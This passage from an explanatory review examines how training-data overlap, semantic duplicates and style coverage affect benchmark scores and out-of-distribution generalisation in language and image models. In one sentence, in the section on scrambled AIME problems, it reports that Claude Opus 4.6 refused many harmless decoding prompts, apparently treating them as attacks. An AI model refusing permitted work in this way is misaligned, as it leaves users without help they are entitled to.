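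The MBPP results look different. Exact duplicates helped mainly with the seen exercises, which is what memorisation would produce. Semantic duplicates raised accuracy by 7 to 9 points on both the seen and unseen halves, and by 12 points on the control, another set of Python exercises called HumanEval. This pattern fits a broader skill better than shallow generalisation, although each score has a standard error of more than 3 points. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates gave little or no gain, and the model had already trained on about half of the benchmark.

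Semantic duplicates therefore produced the shallow pattern only on MuSR, where the control, TrueDetective, is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective before fine-tuning, and random guessing scores about 24%. A test that hard may remain too hard even after the model's reasoning improves, so the flat score is little evidence that nothing transferred. The control for ZebraLogic, ARC-Challenge, is also a poor match because it consists of science questions. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend controls that come from the same field as the test and on which the model scores well above chance.

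### Four duplicates in 10,000 examples

The fine-tuning data in those experiments consisted entirely of duplicates, which are much rarer in real training data. About 40% of the 0.1% of texts most similar to a given MBPP item were duplicates of it, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimated a natural duplicate rate of 0.4 × 0.001, or 4 in 10,000, for each test item. They then fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary post-training examples, and separately on a version of the data in which they replaced 500 of these with semantic duplicates of MuSR mysteries, four for each of 125 test items. The table shows accuracy on the other 125 items after ten passes through the data.

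| Model | Ordinary data | With semantic duplicates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 points |

All three differences are statistically significant. For Olmo 3, however, there was no gain after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the model trained on ordinary data got worse.

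The rate may also be unrealistic for this benchmark. It comes from elementary programming exercises, which many people write and publish, whereas the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR items in the data they searched. Because they duplicated 125 items at once, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training set. The experiment shows that a modest amount of practice material can raise a benchmark score by 10 points, but it does not show how much of any published score comes from such material. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that soft contamination, their term for contamination by semantic duplicates, explains part of the recent rise in reasoning scores, but they do not consider the gains illusory.

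### Broad and narrow training data

Zou and colleagues conclude in *Benchmark Shadows* that more varied training data should produce broader skills, if practice with one type of question mainly improves performance on that type. This conclusion goes further than their controlled experiments. They trained a small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, from scratch several times. In the first half of training, one version received varied data, another received a random tenth of that data repeated ten times, and a third received the data after a language model had rewritten it in simpler words and converted its computer code to JavaScript. All three received the same varied data in the second half.

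Neither of the narrower datasets was made to resemble a benchmark, and the researchers compared these models by parameter statistics instead of test scores. One statistic, the share of parameter matrices whose structure falls in a range associated with good training, ended at 78.6% with varied data, 81.3% with repeated data and 77.2% with simplified data. Changing only the learning-rate schedule had a far larger effect, lowering it to 61.2%. The simplified data also left irregularities in particular layers, but without test scores it is unclear whether these affected the model's abilities.

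The benchmark evidence comes from released models that process both images and text. AndesVL-4B scored 96% on a test of reading documents, slightly above Qwen3-VL-4B's 95.3%, but on MathVision, a test of visual mathematics, it scored 27% and Qwen3-VL-4B scored 52%. Training data concentrated on documents could produce this pattern, but so could other differences between the models, and Zou and colleagues describe the comparison as correlational.

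### New questions in an old style

Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, so many researchers change the test instead. Others train models only on old text, or use questions that postdate the training data. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems in the style of the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. People wrote the problems without help from language models, and the researchers matched them to GSM8K in number of solution steps and size of answers. When other people tried to pick out the one new problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

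The models with the largest drops scored about 8% lower on the new set, GSM1k, than on GSM8K. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that some had partly memorised it. But the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop, and Phi-2, a small model that lost 6%, still solved over half of the new problems. Memorising particular questions therefore contributed little to most scores, although practice with GSM8K-style problems would help equally on both sets.

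Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced GSM-Symbolic in 2024 to test models on existing questions with the names and numbers changed. In one GSM8K question, James sends a 3-page letter to each of 2 friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 624. If he sends 5-page letters to 3 friends, the answer is 1,560, and a model that still answers 624 has probably recalled the original. Mirzadeh and colleagues made 50 versions of each of 100 questions and tested 25 models. They found lower scores on the new versions and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Golsefid (2026) reports in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* that adding one irrelevant clause, in a harder variant, reduced accuracy by up to 65%.

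### Other causes of a drop

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models on the versions with new names and numbers. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. The comparison depends on 100 original questions, and a score of 80% on that many has a standard error of 4 points. The other twelve models may have got slightly worse, but there are too few questions to tell.

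The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, which makes the arithmetic harder. After Długosz and colleagues adjusted for this, four of the eight models no longer showed a significant drop. Five of the eight showed no significant drop under any of the four alternative prompt formats they tried. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which they found no explanation for the drop other than patterns learned from the training data.

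These were older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and larger models have since mostly mastered the test. *Adaptive Coopetition* (2025) describes GSM-Symbolic as saturated for DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o. Small models still lose accuracy. In *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026), three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters scored 69% to 71% on GSM-Symbolic after standard fine-tuning on worked solutions, below their GSM8K scores. A high score does not prove a broader ability, because each new version is a semantic duplicate of the original question by Spiesberger and colleagues' definition, so knowing how to solve the original is enough.

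Golsefid altered the same 100 questions in more ways and tested four models. The stronger models did well with paraphrases, typos and format changes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also did well with irrelevant context. But all four did poorly on questions with an impossible premise, where they tended to calculate an answer instead of pointing out the problem. Practice on benchmarks where every question has an answer might encourage this.

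Models differ more in accuracy when the questions are harder to recognise. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) transformed the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing the words, interleaving two problems or writing the text in a zigzag. They told the model how to decode the text. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for the open model Qwen3-30B. Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 52% because it refused many of the prompts. Its safety training may have led it to treat scrambled text as an attack.

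None of these drops measures memorisation, because a model that cannot decode the text will fail even on problems it could otherwise solve. If it does decode the text, it may still recall the unchanged answer.

Counterfactual variants instead change a rule that people usually take for granted. In base 9, for example, 38 + 24 is 63, so a model that answers 62 has probably added in base 10. Other wrong answers are harder to interpret, because unfamiliar arithmetic also makes slips more likely. Golikov and colleagues included a mild counterfactual variant that redefined words so that "most" meant "least", and all eight of their models handled such substitutions relatively well.

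### When the remembered answer is wrong

Altered puzzles provide clearer evidence of recall if the change makes the puzzle easier and the famous answer wrong. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) pairs 30 riddles with versions altered in this way. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

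Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 85% on the original riddles and 51% on the altered ones. Human participants scored 51% on the originals and 81% on the altered ones. In about 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles, they answered as if the trick were still there.

To measure memorisation, the researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue the text. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. A general weakness in reasoning would not produce these opposite trends, so memory very probably contributed to both results.

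However, the size of the gap depends on the conditions. The models ran without extended reasoning and were prompted to give a single answer with a one-sentence explanation. Many of the altered riddles still ended with the question of how the situation was possible, which suggests a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and usually switched to a literal answer when the trick was gone.

Earlier studies found similar errors in logic puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on 25 well-known puzzles and 149 altered versions. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions, often giving remembered solutions that no longer fitted. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changed famous puzzles to make them trivial, and even reasoning models gave the original solution about a fifth of the time.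 When the researchers also changed the setting of the easy puzzles, some models did better on these versions than on the original puzzles. The models could often solve the easy problem, but the familiar wording had led them to the wrong answer.

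## Image models trained on the web and the tests that are still new to them

Two pictures can share a style without sharing a subject. A sketch of a dog doesn't duplicate a sketch of a cat, but it may be less unfamiliar to a model trained on many sketches of cats. Researchers can sort pictures by style automatically, so they can remove from the training data either the pictures most similar to those in a test or all pictures in the test's style, then retrain the model and compare the results.

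### Tests designed for ImageNet

ImageNet covers 1,000 classes, nearly always in photographs. Researchers built test sets that change the appearance of these classes to measure how well models trained on ImageNet still recognise them. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, weather effects or digital artefacts to ordinary test photographs. Few training images looked like any of these, so the tests were out of distribution in style or image quality, but not in subject.

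Models trained on ImageNet did much worse on such tests. But those that did better on ordinary photographs usually also did better on the unusual pictures, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, define it by the condition

$$\left|\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}})\,\right| \le \epsilon$$

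where one slope $a$ and one small $\epsilon$ have to fit every model. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts an accuracy into standard deviations of a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. On that scale, the models lie close to a straight line.

CLIP, which OpenAI trained in 2021 on 400 million captioned web images, was far above the line. One network converts an image into a list of numbers and another does the same for a caption, and training makes the two lists similar for matching pairs and dissimilar for the rest. CLIP can then classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". It scored 63% on ordinary ImageNet test photographs and 42% on the sketches. An ImageNet model that scored 68% on the photographs would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches.

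But the web contains many sketches. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched for the test pictures in LAION-400M, an open collection of captioned web images that researchers use to train their own versions of CLIP. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch pictures there, but of only 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy was 35% on sketches with no similar picture in LAION and up to 69% on sketches with a duplicate. This correlation does not prove that the duplicates helped, because clear, conventional drawings may be both easier to recognise and more common on the web.

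### Removing the most similar pictures

Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore retrained CLIP without the most similar pictures. They first removed near-copies within LAION, which left 199 million images and barely changed CLIP's scores, and added ImageNet's training set. An existing CLIP model converted each picture into a list of numbers, and they measured the similarity of two lists $u$ and $v$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

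$$s(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

For each test picture, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and removed every LAION picture that was more similar than that. By this measure, the remaining data were no closer to the test than ImageNet is. (The measure depends on a CLIP model's own representation, with the risks described earlier for such distances.)

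For ImageNet-Sketch, the rule removed 8.3 million training pictures, and accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The close matches account for only about 5 of the 36 points by which CLIP exceeded the 14% expected of an ImageNet model. When the researchers applied the rule to six test sets at once, it removed 12.4 million pictures. Accuracy was then 44.1% on sketches, and on renditions it fell from 72.9% to 67.9%. The researchers concluded that high similarity between training and test pictures was not the main reason for CLIP's performance. They also noted that, for a test sketch of a dog, the rule removed sketches of dogs but left sketches of other animals and objects.

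### Removing a whole style

The same group, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), then removed whole styles from the training data in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures and 12,000 test pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Pictures with fine texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled LAION pictures, set them to 98% precision, and used them to extract 57 million natural images (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition). They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained pictures in the wrong style.

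They trained CLIP from scratch on different datasets of 57 million images. The table shows its average accuracy on the cleaned tests.

| Training images | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on the rendition tests and none on the natural ones. The proportion lost was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images. The renditions themselves were enough to restore the accuracy. Models trained on datasets with 13 or 16 million renditions and no ambiguous pictures did at least as well on the rendition tests as the model trained on the random sample, which included many ambiguous pictures that might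 have helped.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". This is a little too strong, because 17.8% is still far above guessing. At 98% precision, though, up to about a million pictures in LAION-Natural may be misclassified, and some of these could be renditions. Another of their experiments is better evidence of transfer, because models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on the rendition tests. They must have learned something useful about drawings from the photographs.

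### Sketches of other objects

The two results are compatible because the first experiment left most of the renditions in place. The researchers applied their new classifiers to the earlier dataset and found that at least 6.4% of it, about 12 million pictures, were renditions. This is roughly three-quarters of the number the same classifiers identified before the removal. CLIP can recognise a sketched dog without close matches in its training data if it has seen plenty of other drawings, so that only the combination of subject and style is new. It does much worse if it has seen hardly any drawings and the style itself is new.

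Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues compared these cases in one controlled experiment in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025). They trained small CLIP models mostly on photographs, with pictures in other styles added, and always tested them on sketches of the same classes.

| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
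| Other styles, such as paintings and clip art | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of other classes among the possible answers | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of objects that are not possible answers | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on paintings and clip art improved performance on sketches, so related styles can partly cover a missing one. Adding sketches of unrelated objects helped further, as the first LAION experiment would suggest, but the model still scored 7 points below one trained on sketches of the tested classes.

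The 28.1% is surprising because that model had seen sketches, yet did slightly worse than the one that had seen none. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, treating every sketch as one of the classes it had seen sketched. The result improved to 36.9% when those classes were removed from the possible answers, which supports this explanation. More coverage of a style can therefore hurt if it comes with a misleading pattern. For the rough doodles in the Quickdraw collection, even a varied training set did not produce good generalisation.

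### DomainBed in and out of pretraining

Many researchers now start from CLIP instead of training image models from scratch. They fine-tune it on several styles or settings and test it on one they left out. DomainBed is a standard collection of such tests, but CLIP may have learned the left-out style during pretraining.

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) split five DomainBed datasets by the cosine similarity between CLIP's representations of each test picture and its correct label, measured before fine-tuning. Pictures with a similarity between 0.21 and 0.40 went into the "in-pretraining" set, and those between 0.15 and 0.21 into the "out-of-pretraining" set. They discarded pictures below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and above 0.40, where the picture often contained the written name of the object.

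CLIPood, a method that fine-tunes CLIP while keeping it close to its original state, scored 84.7% on the in-pretraining pictures and 57.1% on the others. Models trained directly on the left-out styles scored 91.0% and 75.8%. The second set is harder even with direct training, but CLIPood also fell further behind the directly trained models on it, by 19 points compared with 6 on the first set.

Much of that shortfall comes from one dataset, TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife pictures from automatic cameras. On the out-of-pretraining pictures in that set, CLIPood scored 19.9% and the directly trained model scored 83.2%. Across the other four datasets, the shortfall averages less than half a point on in-pretraining pictures and about 8 points on out-of-pretraining ones, so the pattern remains but is weaker than the overall averages suggest.

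The names of the two sets are also misleading, because the split measures how well CLIP had learned to match a picture with its label, not whether its training data included similar pictures. When Teterwak and colleagues searched LAION for the nearest picture to each test picture, similarity predicted accuracy only weakly. A car that takes up a small part of a street scene may have a low score even if CLIP trained on thousands of such scenes. The experiment shows that fine-tuning seldom repairs what CLIP learned badly, but it provides less evidence about why CLIP learned it badly.

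### Distortions that are rare on the web

ImageNet-C tests models on distortions such as blur, noise and compression artefacts, which are common online and so no longer unfamiliar to models trained on web images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions for *LAION-C* that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of unrelated pictures with matching colours, and another covers it with small patches of other photographs. The other four redraw it in bent vertical lines, shift its strips and colours like a digital glitch, scatter geometric shapes over it, or make alternate squares lighter and darker. Each distortion has five strengths, and the task is to choose among 16 broad categories such as dog, boat and chair.

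*LAION-C* gives several reasons to think that its distortions are new. A search of LAION easily turned up pictures resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions. On a standard measure of the distance between image collections, computed from CLIP's features, LAION was about 70 from LAION-C and about 40 from ImageNet-C. Models also did worse on LAION-C, but this is weak evidence, since a familiar distortion can destroy information too. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) found that resampling and geometric distortions reduced the accuracy of recent vision-language models by up to 34 points, although resized pictures are very common on the web.

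Nineteen people took the LAION-C test in a dark laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and had 2 seconds to choose a category. The table compares their accuracy with that of the best model on each distortion.

| Distortion | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitch | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
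| Light and dark squares | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

The best model, a large network called EVA, averaged 67.5% over all six distortions, while the best people averaged 55.2%. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, scored 54.1%. A ResNet-50, a standard older network trained only on ImageNet, scored 19.9%. If the distortions are as rare on the web as they seem, having seen them in training cannot explain the large models' success. A web-trained model appears to have learned something that works on an unfamiliar kind of picture, which the experiments with sketches gave less reason to expect.

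However, the photographs under the distortions come from ImageNet's validation set, and most of the leading models had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so only the distortion was new to them. The models also have a clear lead on only three distortions, and they may have had an advantage on two of these, stickers and geometric shapes. At the highest strengths, both hide over 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models then rely on what remains of the background. In addition, EVA was trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, which resembles recognising an object partly covered by stickers. Such training is not sufficient, since BEiT-v2, which was trained in the same way, scored 43.8% with stickers but only 11.8% with geometric shapes.

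### Subgroups where better models do worse

A good average on an unfamiliar test can hide cases in which the model relies on a shortcut. Models that score higher on familiar data often also score higher on unfamiliar data, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Researchers have often taken this pattern as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare, because a model that improved by exploiting them should do worse on a test where they fail. Salaudeen and colleagues checked whether the pattern also holds within parts of a test set.

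The researchers trained up to 4,200 varied models per dataset. They then used an optimisation program to search the out-of-distribution test set for a large group of examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. They confirmed the reversal on models they had not used in the search.

The largest reversal was in chest X-rays, where models had to detect whether an image showed any abnormality. The training images came from four collections and the test images from a fifth. In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 over all 71,433 test images, but −0.60 on a group of 55,000 of them (77%). Overall accuracy can still rise when accuracy on that group falls. If a model with higher in-distribution accuracy does 1 point worse on 77% of the images and 10 points better on the remaining 23%, its overall accuracy is about 1.5 points higher.

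The reversed group made up about a quarter of the TerraIncognita test pictures but only 6% of those in PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The correlation stayed positive in random groups and was near zero for the pictures that models most often got wrong, so general difficulty does not explain the reversal. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute it to shortcuts, though they could seldom identify them. In the X-ray group, one category of lung-lining abnormality was more common than in the full test set (68% against 61%).

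They did not find the reversal in vision-language models tested without further training, where correlations on the selected groups ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. This could mean that web-scale training reduces reliance on these shortcuts. But the datasets are public, so the models may have trained on data from both sides of the supposed shift, leaving no shift to measure.

### Secret training data

When a vision-language model's training data are secret, outsiders can only argue indirectly that a test is new. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) assume that a model learns little about objects that are incidental to a scene or have an unusual form. They used two open models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well each picture matched the name of an object in it. An object counted as out of distribution if its score was very low or if another category scored higher. The hard set contains the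 cases that both models marked as out of distribution, and models taking the test must say whether a picture contains the object.

GPT-4o answered 92.0% of the ordinary questions correctly and 65.1% of the hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. Google's Gemini fell from 91.1% to 63.5%.

To support the claim that the benchmark is new to the models, Lin and colleagues applied the same selection rules to training images and searched for the resulting image–text pairs in the training data of 50 open models. They judged the overlap negligible for 49 of them. They then used a statistical test to argue that the benchmark resembles the set they had searched for. Their evidence for closed models is that accuracy fell by a similar amount.

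This last step is close to circular. The selection favours objects that CLIP and BLIP-2 recognise poorly, and other models may also recognise them poorly because the objects are small or partly hidden. Many of the pictures also come from the validation set of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that Lin and colleagues themselves name among the usual training sources for such models. A bicycle in the corner of a COCO photograph may be hard to spot without being new in style, subject or setting.

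Their own results give another reason to separate difficulty from novelty. When they asked the models to analyse each picture step by step, Gemini's accuracy on the hard set rose from 63.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-4o's overall performance got worse. Gemini's training data had not changed, so missing coverage cannot fully explain its original drop in accuracy.

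## New combinations and longer versions of familiar problems

Compositional generalisation is success on new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a model trained on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats would need it to recognise a sketch of a dog. Most sentences and computer programs are also new combinations, because people build them from a limited stock of words or commands. Length generalisation is success on problems that are longer, or take more steps, than any in the training data.

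### The digit that never changed

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, argued that the neural networks psychologists then used as models of the mind could handle some new combinations of familiar features, but not inputs with an unfamiliar feature. He described each input as a list of on-or-off features. His training space contains every input whose feature values all occur somewhere in the training data, whether or not they occur together.

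If a training set of ten-digit binary numbers contains only 0000000000 and 1111111110, the first nine digits take both values, but the last is always 0. The training space therefore contains all 512 even numbers and no odd ones.

Marcus trained a network with ten input units, ten hidden units and ten output units to copy ten-digit binary numbers. It learned the task perfectly when he trained it on all 1,024 numbers. When he trained it only on the even numbers, it turned 1111111111 into 1111111110. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples did not help. People shown similar examples consistently copied the final 1, but the network's answer also fitted the data, since every training example had ended in 0.

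The failure follows from how the network learns. After each example, training changes the connection from unit $i$ to output unit $j$ by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,\delta_j\,a_i$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $a_i$ is the activity of unit $i$ and $\delta_j$ is the error signal at output $j$. The last input unit was always at 0, so its connections never changed from their random starting values. On the output side, $\delta_j$ depends on the target for unit $j$ alone. Nine output units learned to copy their digits, but the tenth learned only to stay off.

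Other designs avoid the problem. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, notes that a network that receives the whole number as a single quantity can copy any number through one connection of weight 1. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) repeated the task with five-digit numbers and found that a plain network failed on odd numbers, while a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, generalised. Inductive bias determined the answer, as it did for the grower's prediction at 40 degrees.

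Training a network on a digit in one task may not help it handle that digit in another. Marcus first trained a network to copy all the numbers, odd and even, and then to reverse the digits of even numbers. It still could not reverse odd numbers. The last digit of an odd number was inside the training space for copying but outside it for reversal.

The training space and the training distribution can differ, although Marcus uses the terms interchangeably in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). Tests of compositional generalisation often exclude one combination from training while keeping all its parts. That combination is inside the training space but outside the support of the training distribution.

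### Jumping twice

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a test in which a network translates simple commands into actions. For example, "jump around right" means turning right and then jumping, four times. The test contains 20,910 commands built from thirteen words. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were then standard for machine translation.

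| Training commands | Test commands | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Random 4% (about 840) | The rest | about 93% |
| Random 2% (about 420) | The rest | about 54% |
| Up to 22 actions | 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% at best |

The random tests were easier than they look, because the networks mostly had to combine simple commands they had seen in training. Many SCAN commands join two simpler ones with "and" or "after", and even the 2% training sample contained every simple command that occurred in its test set.

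On longer sequences, the networks succeeded almost only when the length was just above the training limit, and accuracy dropped sharply between 25 and 26 actions. They failed partly because they stopped at the wrong point. When the researchers supplied the correct length, the best network's accuracy rose to 60.2%, but it still made many mistakes on the longest sequences.

In another test, the training data included "jump" only as a command by itself, while "walk" and "run" also appeared in longer commands. The network then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice". *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports an average accuracy of 100% on a random split of SCAN but 12.5% on a split that required systematic rules. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), a follow-up study that rearranged more familiar words confirmed that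 the networks did not learn compositionally.

A good SCAN score does not prove a general skill either. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) reversed the task, so that models had to recover the command from the actions. Success on SCAN did not guarantee success on this version.

Five years later, Lake and Baroni reported in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) that a standard network could recombine words much as people do if it had practised doing so. They trained it on a series of small artificial languages, each with its own grammar. In each one, it had to work out the meanings of words from a few examples and then interpret new combinations. Of the seven models they compared, only this one was both as systematic and as flexible as people.

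The result counters the old claim that neural networks cannot be systematic. However, although each test language is new to the network, it comes from the same kind of generator as the training languages, so training thoroughly covers the task of learning a small language and recombining its words. Testing whether the skill goes further would require a language built on different principles.

### Two operations on four letters

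Modern language models usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested whether models that reason this way can handle new combinations. They trained language models from scratch on strings of letters, so they knew exactly what the training data contained.

The main experiments used two operations. "Substitute" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and "rotate" moves the first letter to the end. Substituting and then rotating turns ABCD into NOPQ and then OPQN. The model had to write both the intermediate string and the answer.

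| Pairs in training | Pair in test | Intermediate string correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except rotate–rotate | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except substitute–substitute | Substitute–substitute | 100% | 0.01% |
| Substitute–rotate only | Rotate–substitute | 0% | 100% |

In the first two tests, the model carried out the first operation correctly and then continued as in a familiar pair. In the third, it carried out the operations in the order it was trained on. The answer was still right because the order doesn't affect the result. Rotating ABCD first gives BCDA, and substituting then gives OPQN again. When the researchers added an operation for which order does matter, the model got both the steps and the answer wrong.

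Changing the length had similar effects. Models trained only on four-letter strings got every three-letter and five-letter string wrong, because they added or dropped letters to keep the familiar length. Models trained only on two-step problems failed on both one-step and three-step problems, so difficulty was not the cause.

The third kind of shift was in format. Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced pieces of the question, and accuracy fell steadily as the share of altered pieces rose. Deleting a letter from the string removes information the model needs, so some of this loss is not due to the change in format.

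Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned two larger pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the same kind of data. Both scored 100% on familiar pairs of operations. Their accuracy fell to 8.5% and 0.01%, respectively, on a new pair of familiar operations, and to 32% and 10% with 5% noise in the question. They conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

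### From toy models to frontier models

The theory in the study does not support so general a conclusion. For a loss between 0 and $B$ and a training set of $n$ examples, Zhao and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\text{TV} + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the training and test distributions differ. It reaches its maximum of 1 when they have no cases in common, as with any pair of operations held out of training. The bound is then at least $2B$, although the loss cannot exceed $B$, so it allows perfect success as well as total failure.

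The experiments are better evidence, but their training data had very little variety. Two operations make only four pairs, and the model trained on three. When rotate–rotate was the missing pair, every training example that began with a rotation continued with a substitution. The model had no evidence that anything else could follow a rotation, just as Marcus's network had no evidence that the last digit could vary. Similarly, models trained on strings of a single length had no evidence that length could vary. When Zhao and colleagues varied the effective length of the training text, performance on other lengths improved.

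Models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters performed similarly, which is good evidence that size alone does not produce a general rule from such narrow data. But frontier models also differ from these in the variety of their training data, which can matter a great deal. On SCAN, increasing the share of commands used in training from 1% to 4% raised accuracy on the remaining commands from about 5% to 93%.

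Fine-tuning a pretrained model on the narrow data tests what the model learned from that data, which may be a fixed template. It does not test whether the model could follow the two operations if someone explained them in plain words. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial tasks may miss much of the richness of natural language. They also could not measure how far a test is from the training data of commercial models, because that data is undisclosed.

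Zhao and colleagues found that models quickly learned an unseen pair when examples of it made up only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. A model that needs so few examples has probably already learned much of what the new pair requires, though Zhao and colleagues take the result as a sign that success depends on similar examples in training.

Some large models clearly can combine operations in unusual ways. GPT-5.4 lost little accuracy on the scrambled competition problems described earlier, although it had to decode each one first. Nobody has checked its training data for similar exercises, but few documents can contain olympiad problems written in a zigzag. The toy experiments show that a model can write out steps without having learned a general procedure, but they leave open how general a procedure a model can learn from far more varied data.

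### When extra context teaches the wrong rule

How a model reads its own reasoning can also affect whether it generalises. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a model using ordinary chain of thought with a recursive model, which solves each subproblem in a separate context. They trained both on arithmetic expressions in which only the last digit of each result counts.

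One of the expressions is add(square(double(2)), 1). Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring that gives 16, which counts as 6, and adding 1 gives 7. The chain-of-thought model writes these steps in one growing text and can read all of it at every step. The recursive model opens a fresh context containing only square(double(2)), opens another inside it for double(2), and passes back only the results. Both models used the same six-layer network and were trained on the same worked solutions, none longer than 595 tokens (words or symbols).

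| Length of worked solution, relative to the training limit | Recursive model | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Guessing among ten possible answers scores about 10%, so the chain-of-thought model was soon doing little better than chance. Random slips at a constant rate cannot explain this, because a model with 99.6% accuracy near the training limit would then still score about 99% at twice the length.

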